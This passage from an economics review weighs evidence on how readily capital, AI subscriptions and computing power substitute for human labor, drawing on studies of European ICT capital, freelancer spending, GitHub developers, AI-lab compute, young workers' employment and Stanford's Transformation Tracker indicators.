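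They also observe that inventors have mostly tried to save labor. If an economy had 100 workers and 1,000 equivalent robots, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. This is a good argument against near-perfect substitution with abundant capital, but a weak one against an elasticity of 1.3, because a 1% improvement in an input raises output by 1% times that input's share of income. While labor earns 60% of income, a 1% improvement in labor is worth more than a 1% improvement in capital at any elasticity.

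Trammell and Patel's last argument is that growth at the frontier has been steady for centuries. If capital could sustain growth by itself, each technical advance would have raised the growth rate permanently. But an elasticity slightly above one may not be enough for capital to sustain growth. In the earlier example of an economy that saves a quarter of its output, capital would first have to become about 32 times as productive if the elasticity were 1.3. Raval notes that even at Piketty's highest values, rich countries would have to save much more than they do. Steady growth is therefore compatible with the estimates that Trammell and Patel want to exclude, and the plant-level evidence is a better reason to doubt those estimates.

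### Computers, software and patents

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and all capital group computers with warehouses. *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* (Jerbashian, 2026) separates information and communication technology (ICT) and intellectual property (IP, including software and research) from traditional capital such as buildings and ordinary machinery. Using data on several European countries, Jerbashian finds that labor's elasticity of substitution is above one with ICT and IP capital combined, but below one with traditional capital. When he groups all capital together, the elasticity is below one, though it has risen over time.

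Jerbashian (2024), a draft from that December, covers nine euro-area countries from 1996 to 2020. It estimates an elasticity of 1.19 between labor and combined ICT and IP capital, and 0.75 between labor and traditional capital. Separate estimates for the United States are 1.71 and 0.72, but they use only 24 yearly observations and are sensitive to starting values. The draft's aggregate elasticity for Europe was 1.37 in 1996, higher than either of the two elasticities it combines. The published article reversed the finding that the aggregate is above one, so the aggregate is much less certain than the contrast between the two kinds of capital.

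The estimates require several assumptions:

- Firms are competitive and earn no pure profit, so all income that does not go to workers counts as a return on capital, including any monopoly profit.
- All types of capital earn the same return after depreciation and price changes, which makes it possible to calculate rental prices that nobody observes directly.
- The technology that augments each input improves at a constant rate.
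- Computers and intellectual property combine first with each other, then with labor, and finally with traditional capital.

Jerbashian tried two other ways of combining the inputs, and ICT and IP capital remained a gross substitute for labor in both, with elasticities of 1.58 and 1.21. The assumption about technology is harder to defend, because the main estimates imply that ICT capital more than doubled in efficiency every year while IP capital lost about 10% of its efficiency a year. Jerbashian concedes that the decline is hard to explain in a standard model. The elasticity depends on separating the effects of prices from those of technology, so such implausible rates cast doubt on the estimate of 1.19.

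Eden and Gaggl found that ICT capital, including software, substitutes for labor in the United States. Aum and Shin, using data on South Korean firms, also found that software substitutes for labor, but that computer equipment complements it. AI requires both software and equipment, so it is unclear which estimate applies better to AI.

ICT and IP capital earned about 6% of income in the European sample in 2020, while traditional capital earned 28%. Even so, Jerbashian attributes most of the fall in the labor share to ICT and IP capital. In the draft's simulation, the labor share in 2020 would have been 67.5% instead of 64.2% if this capital had neither grown nor improved since 1996. The simulation holds the other inputs fixed, so it leaves out any adjustment by firms and workers.

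### Inputs that firms buy from others

Most of these studies divide production between a firm's own capital and its own workers, but firms also buy materials, parts and services, some from abroad. In *The Factor Bias of External Inputs*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, Ruzic (2026) finds that these purchases displace labor more than capital. He uses a meta-analysis of earlier estimates and American data for 1963 to 2016.

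Suppose that when wages rise, a manufacturer closes its canteen and hires a catering company. It now has fewer workers but almost as much equipment, so its capital per worker goes up. A study that ignores the catering contract would count this as capital replacing labor, although no machine has taken over any work.

Ruzic estimates that capital per worker responds 40 to 80% more strongly to the price of labor than to the price of capital. For example, if a 1% fall in the price of capital raised capital per worker by 0.5%, a 1% rise in wages would raise it by 0.7 to 0.9%. This could explain why studies based on wages find higher elasticities than studies based on the cost of capital. It also means a single elasticity cannot describe both responses. The response to the price of capital, which is the lower of the two, is the better guide to what happens when AI equipment becomes cheaper.

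Many firms, however, will rent AI as a service instead of owning the equipment. A company that replaces some of its staff with an AI subscription has fewer workers but no additional capital, because the chips belong to the provider. A study of that company's capital and labor would leave out the machines that replaced its workers.

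## Evidence from firms that use AI and from national statistics

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records to follow thousands of businesses from 2021 to 2025, as they cut back on freelancers and began to pay for AI. These records include spending on AI subscriptions, which is missing from data on a company's own capital and labor.

### Freelancers and AI subscriptions

The records come from Ramp, which handles card payments and invoices for businesses and employs Stevens as director of applied sciences. The study compares payments to seven online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, with payments to the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers only firms that used the marketplaces in early 2022. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the AI developers' share rose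 from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that bought freelance work in the spring of 2022 bought none three years later.

Firms might have cut freelance work for reasons unrelated to AI, so Stevens compared firms that had relied on freelancers to different degrees before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, on the assumption that the heaviest users had the most to gain from AI. By the third quarter of 2025, the heaviest users had cut the freelance share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the lightest users, and had raised the AI share by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that the heaviest users spent an extra 3 cents on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance work, though this figure is approximate, since the changes in spending shares imply about 5 cents. The next-heaviest users spent an extra 30 cents. Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between 3 and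 30 cents, which would mean a saving of 70 to 97 cents per dollar.

The saving may also be overstated. Stevens ranked firms by their freelance spending in a single quarter, and some probably ranked high only because they had a large project under way, so their spending would have fallen anyway. Stevens also notes that the heaviest users were spending significantly more on freelancers in late 2021 than in early 2022, so part of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT. The records leave out engineers whom firms hired to make AI work, and they can't show whether AI did the freelancers' work or the firms stopped needing it.

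Even an exact ratio would not give the elasticity, because it does not measure how far the price of AI had to fall before firms switched. Suppose one firm switches from freelancers to AI as soon as AI is 10% cheaper, and another waits until AI is 97% cheaper. If both eventually spend 3 cents on AI for each dollar of freelance work they drop, Stevens's measure is the same for both, although the first firm substitutes far more readily.

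An elasticity for freelancers would not apply to the whole economy either. Freelance marketplaces received less than 1% of these firms' spending, and much of the work on them, such as writing and coding, is unusually easy to hand to AI. Clients can also stop buying freelance work immediately, without dismissing anyone. Some freelance work grows with AI. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that AI-related job posts on Upwork have substantially larger budgets than other posts, mainly because clients buy more hours of work. Stevens accepts that total demand for labor could rise even as individual firms replace freelancers.

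### Substitution within tasks and bottlenecks between them

AI can replace people at some of their tasks without reducing the number of people a firm employs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) measured both effects at publicly traded American companies. They used a language model to extract about a million uses of AI from the online résumés of staff who build AI systems, then matched these uses by wording to the tasks of each occupation. For example, if a bank builds a model to forecast credit risk, its credit analysts' task of reporting on lending risk counts as exposed to AI.

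When a task's exposure to AI rose by one standard deviation, the firm's demand for related skills in its job advertisements fell by 2% relative to other tasks. A one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's average exposure cut its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. However, if the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, workers could spend more time on the others. For example, software that files expense reports frees time for the rest of the job, whereas a customer-service chatbot affects most of an agent's tasks. A one-standard-deviation rise in concentration raised the occupation's share by about 7.5%.

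Firms that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more people. To test whether AI caused this growth, Hampole and colleagues used the fact that some firms had long recruited from universities that later produced many AI specialists. Within firms, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed ones, but the growth of AI-using firms roughly offset this decline. With that growth included, those occupations' share of total employment rose slightly.

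These results do not establish an elasticity above one, even within a single task. In Hampole and colleagues' model, from the first version of the paper, cheaper AI reduces the human work in a task if AI and labor substitute for each other more easily than one task substitutes for another. If the elasticity between tasks were 0.5, an elasticity of 0.8 within the task would be enough to reduce that work. The data end in 2023, so they cover mostly older prediction software and very little generative AI.

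*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines more than 100,000 software developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, with records of their AI use. Autocomplete tools raised the number of code changes that developers submitted by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the gains shrank at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, developers who used AI started 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise.

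Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that still depend on people, and estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume between tasks across the economy. If code and the remaining human work combine in a CES formula with an elasticity of 0.25, and 180% more code yields 30% more releases, then unlimited code would raise releases by only 33%.

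AI could still raise the number of releases much further by taking over or speeding up the remaining human steps. As in the task-based models, this could happen even if the elasticity between the steps stayed at 0.25. The flat usage figures are weaker evidence of a production bottleneck, because people have limited time for apps regardless of how many come out.

### Computing power and researchers in AI companies

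Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power in developing AI models at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek. They compared research computing power per employee with the price of labor relative to computing power, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. Their estimate of 2.58 suggests that the two inputs are strong gross substitutes.

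They then measured computing power by how many experiments it could support at close to the scale of the company's largest models. The elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

The reversal comes from the growth of the models. A unit of computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose, as happens with gross substitutes. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a single frontier-scale experiment rose faster than pay. Experiments therefore took a larger share of spending as their relative price rose, as happens with gross complements.

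As with capital and labor in general, the answer depends on assumptions about technology. The first specification assumes that a unit of computation stays equally useful for research. The second assumes that it becomes a tenth as useful each time the largest models grow tenfold. The truth is probably in between, since researchers can learn a lot from small experiments.

The data are too limited to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. This assumption holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, falling to 1.49 if the data start in 2020 and to 0.89 with another way of calculating the price of computing power.

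Whitfill and Wu ask whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back progress if AI replaced researchers perfectly. Neither estimate therefore measures how well AI replaces researchers. Their elasticity also covers only research at four companies, not production in general.

### Employment of young workers

Payroll data cover far more of the economy than any of these studies. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

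How people use AI seems to matter. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which uses data from the same payroll company, finds that young workers' employment shrank or grew more slowly in occupations where people mostly delegate whole tasks to AI. It finds no clear relationship between young workers' employment and uses in which people and AI work together. One explanation is that AI substitutes more easily for beginners than for experienced staff. If so, a single elasticity for all labor would hide the difference.

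Other researchers dispute that AI is the cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found the same age pattern but saw no link to whether employers encouraged AI use. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the lab's sample, so even a large effect on them would barely change national totals.

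### Nordhaus's tests and the Transformation Tracker

In a 2021 article, Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether an economy is approaching the acceleration in his growth model, and concluded that the acceleration was not near. According to Trammell and Korinek's 2025 survey, he found that capital and labor were still gross complements, growth was not speeding up, and information technology's share of capital was not rising sharply. Any rise in capital's share of income was modest and had other plausible causes. They report that one of them updated the analysis to 2025 and reached the same conclusions.

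Stanford's Transformation Tracker now follows three of Nordhaus's six tests, along with several new indicators. Trammell is on its research team, so the tracker is not fully independent of the survey. The table shows how the July 1, 2026 edition of *Tracking the economic singularity* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) treats each test.

| Nordhaus's test | Transformation Tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|
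| Capital and labor are gross substitutes | Left out |
| Productivity growth is rising | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Strong evidence |
| The ratio of capital to output is rising | Left out |
| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | Mild evidence for equipment, strong for software and research and development (R&D) |
| Productivity gains missing from national accounts are rising | Left out |

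The lab leaves out the elasticity because timely, consistent estimates are hard to produce and interpret. Past estimates disagree widely, which supports that decision. The lab also omits the capital-output ratio because AI could raise or lower it. Companies might first accumulate machines faster than output grows, but once capital could drive growth by itself, each unit of capital would probably produce more and the ratio would fall.

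Two of the tracker's 12 indicators showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six showed none. In May, two had shown strong evidence and three had shown mild evidence. Output growth was neutral, while real interest rates and electricity generation showed mild evidence. The lab saw no decisive evidence overall.

#### What counts as strong evidence

For most indicators, the lab fits a trend to data from 1997 to 2019, then simulates what would have happened if the trend had stopped in 2010. It compares the latest one-year average with the simulated values. An indicator counts as strong evidence if that average is at or above their 95th percentile, and as mild evidence if it is between the 80th and 95th.

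An indicator can therefore be rated strong just because an old trend continued. If capital's share of income had risen by 0.2 percentage points every year since 1997, it would have been 3 points above its 2010 level by 2025, even if AI had changed nothing. The lab counts such trends deliberately, because it regards their persistence as evidence. But both indicators rated strong were continuing long upward trends, so their ratings are not evidence of a recent break caused by AI. Capital's share can also rise when the elasticity is below one.

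If all 12 indicators had really stayed at their 2010 levels, each would still have a one-in-five chance of a mild or strong rating, so about two or three would get one by chance. Six did, but several of the indicators tend to move together, which makes a cluster of high ratings more likely.

Supply chains provide the most direct evidence on whether machines could soon build machines without people. For each industry, the lab calculates the share of spending on the industry's products that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100%, capital could reproduce itself without labor. The share for electronics was flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry was below its peak from earlier this century. These figures are strong evidence that self-reproducing capital has not yet begun to drive growth.

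Research at the Federal Reserve is consistent with the neutral ratings for productivity. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found a sharp rise in data-center investment but only small effects of AI on productivity and employment. They think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, so economy-wide data still provide little evidence of how far AI could replace labor.

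### Would the statistics give any warning?

Trammell and Korinek object that conventional statistics might give almost no warning if AI automated research before production. They calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Nvidia's total computing capacity had been doubling about every ten months. Better software running on existing chips could therefore cause a large jump in research, with no earlier change in growth or in capital's share of income.

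The objection is strong for research but weaker for production, because companies would still have to build the better robots that AI designed, and the factories and power plants they need. Investment and electricity use would probably rise before most of the extra output appeared. The delay between the first discoveries and their effects on production would also depend on how heavily research relied on large experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates don't settle that question.

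A gradual transformation would be easier to detect in advance. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year only after capital's share of income has doubled from its present level of around 40% to about 80%. A rise in real interest rates could be an earlier sign, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. But this sign would appear only if investors expected the transformation, and real rates can rise for many other reasons.

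A change in the elasticity itself might go unnoticed for years. Suppose AI suddenly raised it to 2 in an economy where capital earns 40% of income, and effective capital then grew 3% a year faster than effective labor. After five years, capital's share would have risen only to about 42%, which economists could easily attribute to something else. Growth would also have changed little by then, so the delay in noticing would matter less than after a sudden improvement in the machines. The neutral ratings are therefore good evidence that rapid, capital-driven growth has not begun, but weak evidence that the elasticity is still below one.
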